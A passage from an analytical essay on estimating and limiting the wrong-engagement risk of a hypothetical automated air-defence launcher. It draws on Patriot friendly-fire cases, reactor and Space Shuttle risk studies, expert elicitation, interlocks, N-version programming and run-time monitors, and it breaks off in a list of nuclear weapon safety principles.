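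After the first shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. In the second shootdown, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

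A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found wider problems. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries also received little information from other radars. Their displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

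According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a series of earlier operational tests had also revealed the classification errors, but the Army didn't fully correct them or teach crews about them. It assumed that crews would catch the computer's mistakes and never tested whether they could. Hawley puts the time available for the decision on the Tornado at under ten seconds, while a British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* put it at about a minute. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters when assessing the launcher's hold-fire button, because a trained crew might check a track in a minute but can do little more than trust the computer in ten seconds.

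### Choosing the denominator and the comparison class

Even the number of failures in 2003 depends on the definition of failure. Hawley counts two wrong engagements among 11 by American units, or 18%. *Machine Failing* gives three out of 12 because it includes a Patriot radar that locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot then fired on the battery. Patriot launched nothing, so under the launcher's definition, which counts launches, this was a near miss and the right count is two.

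The choice of denominator matters far more. The table converts the two shootdowns into rates and applies them to the invented fleet, which has 50 launchers and meets 50,000 friendly and civilian tracks a year.

| Denominator for the two shootdowns | Patriot's rate | Wrong engagements a year by the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 60 batteries for 30 days | 1 in 900 battery-days | About 20 |
| 11 engagements | Nearly 1 in 5 | About 4, if it also fires correctly at 20 hostile aircraft |
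| 41,000 sorties | About 5 in 100,000 | About 2.4, if one sortie equals one track |
| 2.46 million possible sightings | About 1 in 1.2 million | About 0.04 |

The highest figure is about 500 times the lowest. They all come from the same two shootdowns.

The rate per engagement is the least suitable for the launcher, because it depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine and Patriot had hit the same two aircraft, the rate would have fallen from 18% to about 2%, although friendly pilots would have been in no less danger. The rate is still useful to a commander who wants to know how often a Patriot launch was a mistake.

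Sorties don't correspond one-to-one with demands, because one flight over Iraq could pass through several batteries' zones or none. The Defense Science Board put possible sightings of friendly aircraft "in the millions", and multiplying 41,000 sorties by 60 batteries gives a consistent figure of 2.46 million. But that multiplication assumes every battery could see every flight, so the result is far too high for batteries spread across several countries.

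If the average sortie crossed five zones, there would have been 205,000 demands and a rate of about one in 100,000, at which the invented fleet would make a wrong engagement every two years. The five is a guess, which a military could replace by comparing flight records with the positions of its batteries. Because the rate rests on only two events, its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 850,000 to one in 28,000. Even the lowest rate in that range would give the launcher fleet about six times its tolerable number of wrong engagements.

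The assessor must also decide which wars to include. Coalition aircraft flew more than 100,000 sorties in the 1991 war, when Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft. Adding those sorties lowers the rate from one in about 20,000 to one in about 70,000. There are good reasons to add them. Units used the automatic mode in both wars, and an assessor who picks only the 2003 war because of its accidents will get a rate that is too high. But the software and tactics had changed by 2003. An assessor can best avoid a convenient choice by writing down the rule for inclusion, such as "every war in which units used the automatic mode", before counting the accidents.

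A developer will often argue that its new weapon deserves a lower rate because engineers have fixed the old faults. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the problems of 2003, but according to Hawley, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent." The assessor should reduce the borrowed rate only for repairs that someone has tested with real crews.

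### Other air-defence accidents

The role of automation varies a great deal between accidents, which makes it hard to know which ones belong in the same group.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, could automate much of the work from tracking to firing, but the crew made the decision to fire, about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar. According to *Machine Failing*, Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing while the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. The display didn't show how fast the altitude was changing, so operators had to calculate this by comparing readings. An engineer had unsuccessfully argued for such an indicator during development.

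A second possible cause more closely resembles the launcher's problem with swapped tracks. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have heard that the aircraft was descending. If so, the computer's data were accurate throughout, but the crew was reading data for the wrong aircraft.

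In October 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African Army exercise at Lohatlha, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. The accident often comes up in discussions of autonomous weapons because the gun can aim and fire under computer control, and early press reports suspected the software. The official explanation was a mechanical failure. The computer probably never chose those soldiers as a target, so the accident is poor evidence about how often software picks the wrong target. It is more relevant to the danger of standing near a loaded gun, and an assessor of the launcher would consider it when deciding where the crew should stand during tests.

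In December 2024 another cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. A failure rate based only on the weapon's software would leave out both causes, which is another reason to include crew mistakes in the definition of the failure.

The main case of 2026, the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March during the war with Iran, is still unexplained. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter,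 though many readers would take "air defenses" to mean missile batteries on the ground. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single fighter may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. CENTCOM hasn't confirmed this.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which has entries up to September, still lists the three aircraft only as losses to friendly fire. Counting them as failures of automated air defences would raise the total from two, both in 2003, to five. If a pilot fired the missiles, none of the three belongs in the count. Until investigators publish a cause, an assessor should calculate the failure rate with and without them.

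*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, discusses Patriot together with Iran Air 655 and two later airliner shootdowns, over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. These cases are suitable for studying how operators and computers go wrong together, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate because they include only accidents.

How these accidents happened is probably more useful for assessing the launcher than how often they happened. Testers can create a false hostile track, put the launcher on standby and see what happens when the crew returns it to ready. They can also reassign a track number while the crew is asking about it.

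### Estimates from components

The second way to estimate the probability of a failure is to break it into events common enough to test. A fault tree works back from an accident to its causes. An "and" gate means that all the events below it must occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An "or" gate means that any one of them is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

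Suppose the launcher fires at a friendly aircraft only if the aircraft has no valid identification, the computer then labels it hostile, and the crew then fails to stop the launch. A damaged transponder leaves one track in 200 without valid identification and jamming leaves another three in 200, for a total of one in 50. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Event | Probability | How to check it |
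|---|---|---|
| The track has no valid identification | 1 in 50 | Count such tracks in recorded traffic |
| The computer then labels it hostile | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 such tracks without an error |
| The crew then fails to stop the launch | 1 in 100 | About 300 drills without a miss |

The product is 2 in 10 million, which is the launcher's target. The method's main attraction is that checking this figure takes about 3,300 trials and a count of traffic, while testing the weapon as a whole would take 15 million trials.

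The calculation is valid only if each probability in the table applies when the earlier events have already happened. Suppose the crew stops 99 of 100 wrong launches in drills where the display shows a doubtful track, but only half of them when the display repeats the computer's "hostile" label. If the display normally repeats the label, the final probability is one in 100,000, or 50 times the target. Drills that are easier than the real event therefore make the tree's estimate too low.

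An event tree works in the opposite direction, from a first event to its possible outcomes. Suppose the radar swaps the labels of two aircraft once in 10,000 friendly tracks. The computer identifies both aircraft again and corrects 95% of swaps. In the remaining cases, the crew has less warning and stops nine launches out of ten. A swap therefore leads to a launch 0.5% of the time, which adds 5 launches per 10 million friendly tracks. Including this path raises the total to 7 per 10 million, more than three times the target that the launcher had met without it.

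Analysts who forgot the swap would have reported too low a figure, and component testing could not have revealed the mistake. A tree's total includes only the scenarios that STPA or another hazard analysis has identified.

### Nuclear reactors as a test of the method

The best-known use of these trees is the Reactor Safety Study, which a team led by Norman Rasmussen completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. No large American power reactor had then melted down. The team drew event trees for accidents such as a broken cooling pipe, and fault trees for the pumps, valves and power supplies meant to respond to them. The team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

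The Commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group praised the use of fault and event trees and considered the work a real advance. But it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the study greatly understated their uncertainty. Its reasons included thin data, weak statistics and the difficulty of accounting for a single cause that disables several safeguards. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

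Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. By the end of 1979 American power reactors had run for about 430 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2%. The accident is a good reason to doubt the estimate, though it doesn't prove it wrong.

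The study did better at identifying the main sources of risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that smaller leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and both later played a part in the Three Mile Island accident. An assessor can reasonably trust a fault tree's ranking of the launcher's weak points more than its estimate of the total risk.

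### Learning from near misses

The Lewis group also recommended making more use of operating experience, and the Commission began a programme to analyse accident precursors. A precursor is an event that completes part of the path to an accident. Analysts take a real event, such as the failure of a backup pump, and use an event tree to estimate the chance that it would have ended in a damaged core, given what still worked. They add these chances over all events and divide by the reactor-years to get an accident rate, even if no accident has happened.

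The launcher's crew could do the same after one year. The trees above predict that in a year the computer will label one friendly track hostile for lack of identification, and that five labels will be swapped. Suppose the log instead shows five wrong labels and 20 swaps, but the launcher never fired at a friendly aircraft. Each wrong label had a 1% chance of ending in a launch, and each swap a 0.5% chance.

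5 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.15

The expected rate for the fleet is therefore 0.15 wrong engagements a year, 15 times what its owner tolerates. Accident records alone would most likely have taken years to reveal this. The calculation still uses the tree's estimates for the safeguards that remained, so if the estimate of how often the crew would stop a launch is wrong, the calculation won't correct it.

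Minarick and Kukielka published the first such analysis of American reactors in 1982. They reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, identified 169 precursors and estimated the rate of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. This was roughly 35 to 90 times Rasmussen's figure for a meltdown. The nuclear industry replied that their estimate was far too high.

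American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At the rates in the 1982 analysis, they should have had between seven and 18. But operators changed equipment and training after Three Mile Island, partly in response to the precursors, so those rates could have been about right for the 1970s and too high for later decades. Either way, two careful analyses of the same kind of reactor, published seven years apart, gave very different rates.

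Patriot also had precursors, including close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991. Hawley, who describes the reports of them as anecdotal, attributes them to errors in classification and identification. According to *Machine Failing*, pilots feared flying in airspace that Patriot covered because its radars so often locked on to them. The Army could have counted these events and recorded how many safeguards remained each time. Instead, it treated the absence of a shootdown as a success, and Hawley thinks the resulting complacency led it to trust the automatic mode too much.

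Near misses are useful only if units record them honestly and in detail. On 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers at the Borris firing range shot at what they believed was a drone. Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, relaying an AFP news agency report, says flight-tracking data showed an airliner over the area at 2,800 metres. The soldiers first reported that they had fired about ten minutes after the airliner passed, at an object no higher than 200 metres. After witnesses disputed the timing, the defence minister ordered a new report, in which the army conceded that the soldiers had fired earlier than stated and might have done so as the airliner passed.

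An analyst who had only the first Danish report would have recorded nothing. The revised version may describe a serious precursor or a harmless coincidence, depending on a timing difference of a few minutes. The launcher should therefore record the time of every track, label and crew command automatically, so that nobody has to reconstruct the times from memory.

### Asking experts

Where there is no suitable older weapon and no component data, the estimate has to rest on someone's judgement. Patriot's history shows that informal judgement can be badly wrong. Hawley found that Army evaluations relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews with users. Operators new to a function often "don't know what they don't know", so their confidence was weak evidence that the system would work. Crews and trainers also kept believing that Patriot wouldn't confuse aircraft with missiles, even though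 it had done so in tests.

Structured elicitation is meant to improve experts' estimates. The organiser defines the quantity exactly, asks each expert separately and has them explain their reasoning. In a widely used version by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For the launcher, these might include how many aircraft in a past exercise had silent transponders, or how often a similar radar swapped two tracks.

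For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. If an expert is well calibrated, then out of 20 true answers, about one should fall below the range, nine between its lower end and the middle value, nine between the middle value and its upper end, and one above the range. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

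Suppose Anna's counts are one, eight, ten and one, and Ben's are five in each place. Anna's calibration score is about 0.97. Ben's is about 0.0001 because his ranges missed half the answers. Cooke weights each expert by multiplying calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Even if Ben's second score were three times Anna's, she would have more than 99.9% of the combined weight. The organiser can also exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen level.

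Colson and Cooke (2017) tested this on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using 80% of the questions with known answers and tested the combined forecasts on the rest. On an index that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges, these weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Equal weights did somewhat better on calibration alone, so the advantage came from narrower ranges. Cooke invented the method, so independent replication would be useful, but few other ways of using expert judgement have been tested comparably.

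The test gives little information about how well experts estimate very small probabilities. The questions with known answers mostly concern measurable quantities, and hardly anyone knows the true frequency of a one-in-5-million failure. An expert who is good at estimating how often transponders fail may have no idea whether the launcher's failure probability is one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, because both feel like "almost never". Checking the expert's answer would take millions of demands, and the assessor asked the expert because that record doesn't exist.

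The method of combining the answers also makes a large difference when probabilities are this small. Suppose four experts say one in 5 million and a fifth says one in 10,000. The ordinary average is about one in 50,000, or one wrong engagement a year for the fleet. The geometric average, which treats a factor of ten the same in either direction, is about one in 1.4 million, or one wrong engagement every 29 years. The ordinary average is right if there is a one-in-five chance that the fifth expert is correct. Before averaging, the organiser should find out what that expert knows, since the other four may never have seen a radar swap two labels, for example.

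Experts are more useful for estimating the larger probabilities in a fault tree. A trainer who has watched hundreds of drills can sensibly estimate how often a crew will stop a launch within ten seconds, and the organiser can check the estimate in an afternoon.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which people tried all these methods before a long flight record settled much of the argument. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest.

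The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two of them, *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, a rate of about one loss in 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and about 39% under the engineers' estimate of one in 100.

NASA could have drawn a useful estimate of the shuttle's booster risk from the record of older rockets. Feynman describes a range safety officer who had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 more reasonable for mature designs, and perhaps slightly better than one in 100 with special care. Each shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, so its risk from them would be twice the figure for one. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the older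 rockets carried no crew, but the need to protect a crew did not itself make the boosters any safer.

The close match with the final record is partly luck. A leaking booster joint destroyed *Challenger*, as the rocket record might have led people to expect. But *Columbia* broke up because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing, a risk that a count of booster failures doesn't measure.

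Component studies also came fairly close. A probabilistic analysis in 1995 put the risk at about one in 130 per flight, within a factor of two of the final rate. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had studied the shuttle's heat-shield tiles, including the danger from debris that falls off the tank. They estimated the risk from tile failure at about one in 1,000 per flight and attributed most of it to about 15% of the tiles. Foam from the tank did later doom *Columbia*, but it struck a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge, next to the tiles they had studied.

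The engineers' estimates were clearly better than the managers', but even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), Hamlin and colleagues at NASA used 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at different times. They put it at roughly one in ten for the early flights and about one in 90 by the end. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and the largest reductions followed the two accidents, which showed engineers what to fix.

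At a risk of one in ten per flight, NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss. Those successful flights seemed to support the low estimates. Yet the zero-failure bound after 24 flights was about 12%, which still allowed for the one-in-ten risk that most of the borrowed estimates excluded.

Patriot had been in service for 19 years when it shot down the Tornado, so its makers had already had time to find and repair many faults. A new launcher in its first year may be worse than Patriot was in 2003, even if its design is better. In the NASA study, the shuttle's risk was about nine times higher at the start of the programme than at the end. One programme can't establish the right adjustment for another, but an assessor who borrows a mature weapon's rate should at least calculate how a factor of that size would change the estimate.

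## Limiting the damage when the probability is unknown

The failure-rate estimates an assessor can borrow for a new weapon may differ by a factor of several hundred, and there are too few live tests to show which is right. The owner can still limit how much harm each failure can do. If a launcher can fire only two missiles before a person has to approve more, one failure can destroy at most two aircraft, however often failures occur.

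### Damage potential

In Scharre's definition, damage potential depends on the hazard of the task (what the weapon carries, what it attacks and who is nearby) and on the time between the start of a failure and its correction. For a weapon, he adds how fast it engages targets, the size of its magazine and how far it can reach.

Suppose the hypothetical launcher holds 16 missiles and fires one every five seconds, and its crew needs a minute to notice a failure and stop it. The launcher can then fire twelve missiles at the wrong aircraft. If the crew needs only ten seconds, it can fire two, and if the crew needs two minutes, it can fire all 16. With a cap of two shots, the launcher can fire only two missiles in all three cases.

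Within that minute, operators have to understand the problem as well as press a button. In Scharre's account of the Three Mile Island accident, operators took eight minutes to discover that an emergency cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a relief valve was open. A launcher crew that sees a missile leave will probably assume at first that the target was hostile. The cap works even if no one has understood the problem yet.

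The two-shot limit can also weaken the defense. In a raid by six drones, the launcher stops after two shots and waits for approval, and an enemy who knows this can send two cheap decoys first. Crews will want a quick way to release the next two missiles. If they release them out of habit, without checking what the last two hit, the launcher can again fire all twelve without effective review.

Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker and targeting software. A test of that software alone would give all four the same score, but a fault could do more damage in some than in others. A faulty HARM can hit one wrong target close to where its crew aimed it. A faulty Harpy can also hit only one, but it has hours to find it. A hypothetical drone that asks permission before each shot might send one missile astray before its controller stopped approving more. Without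 that restriction, the same drone could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and attack wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

### When a whole fleet fails together

A software flaw in one launcher is probably in all 50, so Scharre also asks militaries to consider aggregate damage potential, the harm that all weapons of one type could do if they failed at once. As with the four fighters in formation, an average failure rate does not show this danger. Suppose each launcher has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. The table compares a fleet whose launchers fail independently with one whose launchers always fail together.

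| On a given day | Independent launchers | Launchers that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that fail | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance that five or more fail | about 1 in 500 million | 0.1% |

The second fleet has failures on far fewer days, but on each of those days all 50 launchers fail. Even with a cap of two shots per launcher, they could fire 100 missiles.

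A real fleet falls somewhere between the two columns. A fault that appears when two tracks cross will usually affect one site at a time. But a fault triggered by the date, a new software version or a signal the enemy broadcasts can affect every site within minutes, as happened to the F-22s when they crossed the date line.

The owner therefore needs limits for the fleet as well as for each launcher. If only ten launchers may be in automatic mode at once, a failure that affects every launcher can wrongly fire 20 missiles instead of 100. The owner can also order every site out of automatic mode after a wrong engagement anywhere, though this comes too late if all the launchers fail in the same minute. Installing updates at a few sites first can limit the damage from faults that a new version introduces.

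Scharre thinks people are safer in this respect because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. He is probably right about thousands, but crews that use the same manual and display do share habits. Patriot operators, for example, shared a habit of trusting the computer.

### Limits on area, time, targets and shots

The US military has long restricted the types of target that autonomous weapons can attack and the area and duration of their search, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

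One example is CAPTOR, a mine that the Navy fielded in 1979. It sat anchored in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. CNAS considers the risk of a wrong engagement extremely low, since there were no civilian objects under the sea and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The mine was safe mostly because of its location, and with the same sonar the risk would have been higher in a busy strait with unannounced submarines.

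LOCAAS, a small flying weapon for finding missile launchers, could travel 70 miles and then search an area of 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders worried that it would attack the wrong targets, especially if the search grew larger or longer. A radio link to an operator would have helped, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

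Limits on area and time work mainly by reducing exposure, but a time limit helps less if difficult tracks are concentrated in the permitted hours. If the hypothetical launchers were in automatic mode for only two hours a day and traffic were spread evenly over the day, they would meet about 4,200 friendly and civilian tracks a year instead of 50,000. However, crews switch to automatic mode during raids, which is also when damaged aircraft return. If half of the 1,000 difficult tracks fall in those two hours, and the launchers fail only on difficult tracks, the time limit halves the risk instead of cutting it to a twelfth.

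Each limit needs its own evidence. For an area limit, testers can fly drones just outside the boundary and check that the launcher does not fire at them, then repeat this with false GPS signals and an old map. They can check a two-shot limit by cutting the power after the first shot, because a counter that restarts at zero would let the launcher fire two more.

A limit on target types is the weakest of these if it relies on the software it is meant to restrain. Restricting the launcher to drones does not protect a transport aircraft if the computer that mislabels it as hostile also labels it a drone. A limit on size or speed, measured by a separate sensor, would add some protection.

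A weapon should also switch itself off when its time is up. The 2012 US directive, as CNAS quotes it, required weapons to finish within the time their operators intended, and otherwise to "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input". But a shut-off can fail, as the M85 bomblet's self-destruct device did in about a quarter of the cases where it had to work. A launcher's timer is much easier to test than that device. Without using any missiles, testers can let the timer run out 3,000 times, in heat, in cold and with a weak battery, to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 times. They should also check what happens when the power fails, because a timer that needs electricity to disarm the launcher leaves it armed when the battery dies. It is better for the launcher to need electricity to stay armed.

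### Two barriers and a shared cause

An interlock is a separate device that can block a launch even if the computer commands it. For the invented launcher, it could be a simple circuit between the computer and the missiles. Because the circuit does so little, testers can send it thousands of wrong launch commands and count how many it lets through.

Suppose the launcher's computer orders a wrong launch on 2 in 1,000 tracks, which is roughly the upper bound from 1,500 clean tracks, and the interlock fails to block one such order in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance of a wrong launch is

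0.002 × 0.001 = 2 in a million

Now suppose 5% of the interlock's failures have a cause that also makes the computer fail on the same track. Those cases have a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The remaining 95% add only about 2 in a million. The table shows the effect on a fleet that meets 50,000 tracks a year.

| Case | Wrong launches per track | Wrong launches a year |
|---|---|---|
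| Independent failures | 2 in a million | 0.1 |
| 5% of interlock failures shared | about 5 in 100,000 | 2.6 |
| The same, with a computer ten times better | about 5 in 100,000 | 2.5 |
| The same, with an interlock ten times better | about 5 in a million | 0.26 |

Improving the computer achieves almost nothing once the shared cause dominates. None of the cases meets the owner's target of 0.01 a year.

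The shared part may be much larger than 5%. In the earlier fault tree, the computer mislabels only aircraft without valid identification. An obvious interlock design, which blocks any launch at an aircraft that sends a valid transponder reply, would stop none of the launches at these mislabeled aircraft. It would still pass a bench test in which every simulated aircraft replied, and the developer could then truthfully report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

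An interlock that blocks launches into the corridor where friendly aircraft return would also protect silent aircraft. But if the interlock and the computer used the same out-of-date airspace plan, both could have the wrong location for the corridor.

Showing directly that the two barriers fail together on fewer than 5 in 100,000 tracks takes about 60,000 trials without a joint failure. It takes less work for testers to list everything both barriers depend on, such as power, antennas, clocks, maps, suppliers and the technician who services them, then remove or corrupt these one at a time and see whether both barriers fail.

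### Programs written by different people

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether a developer can get independence by hiring separate teams, using a problem close to the launcher's. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

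The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with a program they had good reason to trust. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

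One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would have been expected to fail together about 0.3 times. Other pairs never failed together, but a developer who ordered two programs could not have known in advance whether they would.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Several others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Some parts of the problem were hard, and people got them wrong in similar ways without copying each other.

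The experiment has limits, some of which Knight and Leveson point out. They used short programs and one application, and they do not claim that the method never works. They also counted a failure if any of 241 outputs was wrong, and only one of these was the launch decision, so two programs could be counted as failing together when they had made different mistakes. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of inaccurate statements. Even with these limits, the experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence without testing for it.

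Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that programs with very low failure rates fail independently, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

Interest in N-version programming has returned because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. Ten versions from one model may well share more mistakes than ten written by different students, since the same training produced all of them. Likewise, two neural networks trained on the same pictures of aircraft are a poor check on each other.

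A second program can still be useful if disagreement leads to a safe action. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs gave different answers. The launcher could likewise hold fire unless both programs identify the track as hostile. This rule catches every mistake that only one program makes, though holding fire during a raid is less safe than stopping a train.

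### Monitors that take over

A run-time monitor watches a complicated controller and switches control to a simpler one when it detects danger. A good example is Auto GCAS, the US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system for fighters, in which the pilot is the complicated controller.

The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict where the aircraft is heading, and prompts the pilot if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the trade magazine Aerospace Testing International, it then takes control if the pilot doesn't respond, and gives control back once the aircraft is on a safe path. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

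The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These counts of saves omit the times when the system should have acted but did not.

Its designers had an accident record and a safe way to test the dangerous situation, both of which the launcher's designers lack. DefenceTalk reported 34 F-16 ground collisions and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004. For tests, the designers could add a margin of height or point the aircraft at imaginary ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries during one series of flight tests. If all of them succeeded and were independent, they would put the failure rate below about 0.2%.

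Most importantly, the monitor has an easier task than the pilot, because it only needs the location of the ground. A monitor for the launcher would have to determine whether the target is friendly, which is the same problem the computer is already trying to solve. The launcher does have a simple action available, since it can always hold fire, but no data on the positions of friendly aircraft are as reliable as a terrain map.

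The monitor could instead watch for conditions in which the computer is likely to be wrong, such as jamming, two tracks that have just crossed or an unusual number of launches. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose such a monitor for self-parking cars. They use a hazard analysis and a fault tree to find conditions that impair the car's object detector, such as fog or poor light. The monitor then measures those conditions and calculates how far to trust the detector at that moment.

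Such a monitor could switch the launcher from automatic mode to one in which the crew approves each shot. If it flagged all 1,000 difficult tracks a year and 1% of the 49,000 routine ones, each of the 50 crews would get about 30 alerts a year. That is manageable when the alerts are spread out, but many would arrive together in a raid, when the crew has least time. Testers need to measure the dangerous tracks the monitor misses and its false alarms. Air Combat Command made avoiding false alarms a design rule for Auto GCAS, which should activate only when needed to prevent a collision. Pilots would soon want to switch off a system that interrupted them in a dogfight.

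A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the controller it watches. In 2023 an F-16 crashed in South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost the main flight and navigation instruments, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. AFRL says Auto GCAS also relies on GPS. A monitor that took its position from the same unit as the pilot's instruments could therefore fail just when the pilot was most likely to fly into the ground.

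### What a supervising crew can add

People can sometimes stop the first wrong shot, but they more reliably stop the ones after it. Scharre compares this to having a steering wheel in an autonomous car, which is valuable at low speed but gives an inattentive driver only "the illusion of control" at highway speed in dense traffic.

To assess the launcher's crew, testers should insert a false hostile track into an ordinary shift and measure the time until someone presses the hold-fire button. They should give no warning, because crews who know a drill is coming will be much faster. The tests should also include a wrong launch in the middle of a simulated raid and one late at night after hours without traffic.

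A crew that sees only the computer's label for a target cannot independently check that label, so it needs a camera, a radio link to the control tower or a feed from a different radar. The crew must also be able to cut the firing circuit by hand, because a frozen computer will not relay a hold-fire command.

### What nuclear weapon designers did

Nuclear weapon designers face the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, which has never happened. One nearly did in 1961, when a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over North Carolina. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. Weaver, an engineer at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that only one low-voltage switch then prevented a detonation.

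In 1968 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, set targets for the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. In normal storage and use, it must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. Both targets apply only before the weapon receives the signal that begins arming it. Walske specified "per lifetime" and "per accident" because agencies had been calculating different probabilities. Some calculated the probability for one weapon and some for all weapons, and some included the chance that an accident would happen.

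Sandia's engineers could not check these targets by counting accidents. Thirty accidents without a nuclear explosion would only show that the probability per accident was below about 9.5%. The engineers therefore studied how parts behave when they burn or break. They found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and that impacts forced switches closed.

The design they developed in response rests on four principles:

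- Isolation: a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that cause detonation.
- Incompatibility: the only way through the barrier is a switch, called a strong link, that opens the path for one complex signal. Fires and broken wires are extremely unlikely to produce it, and the weapon doesn't store it.
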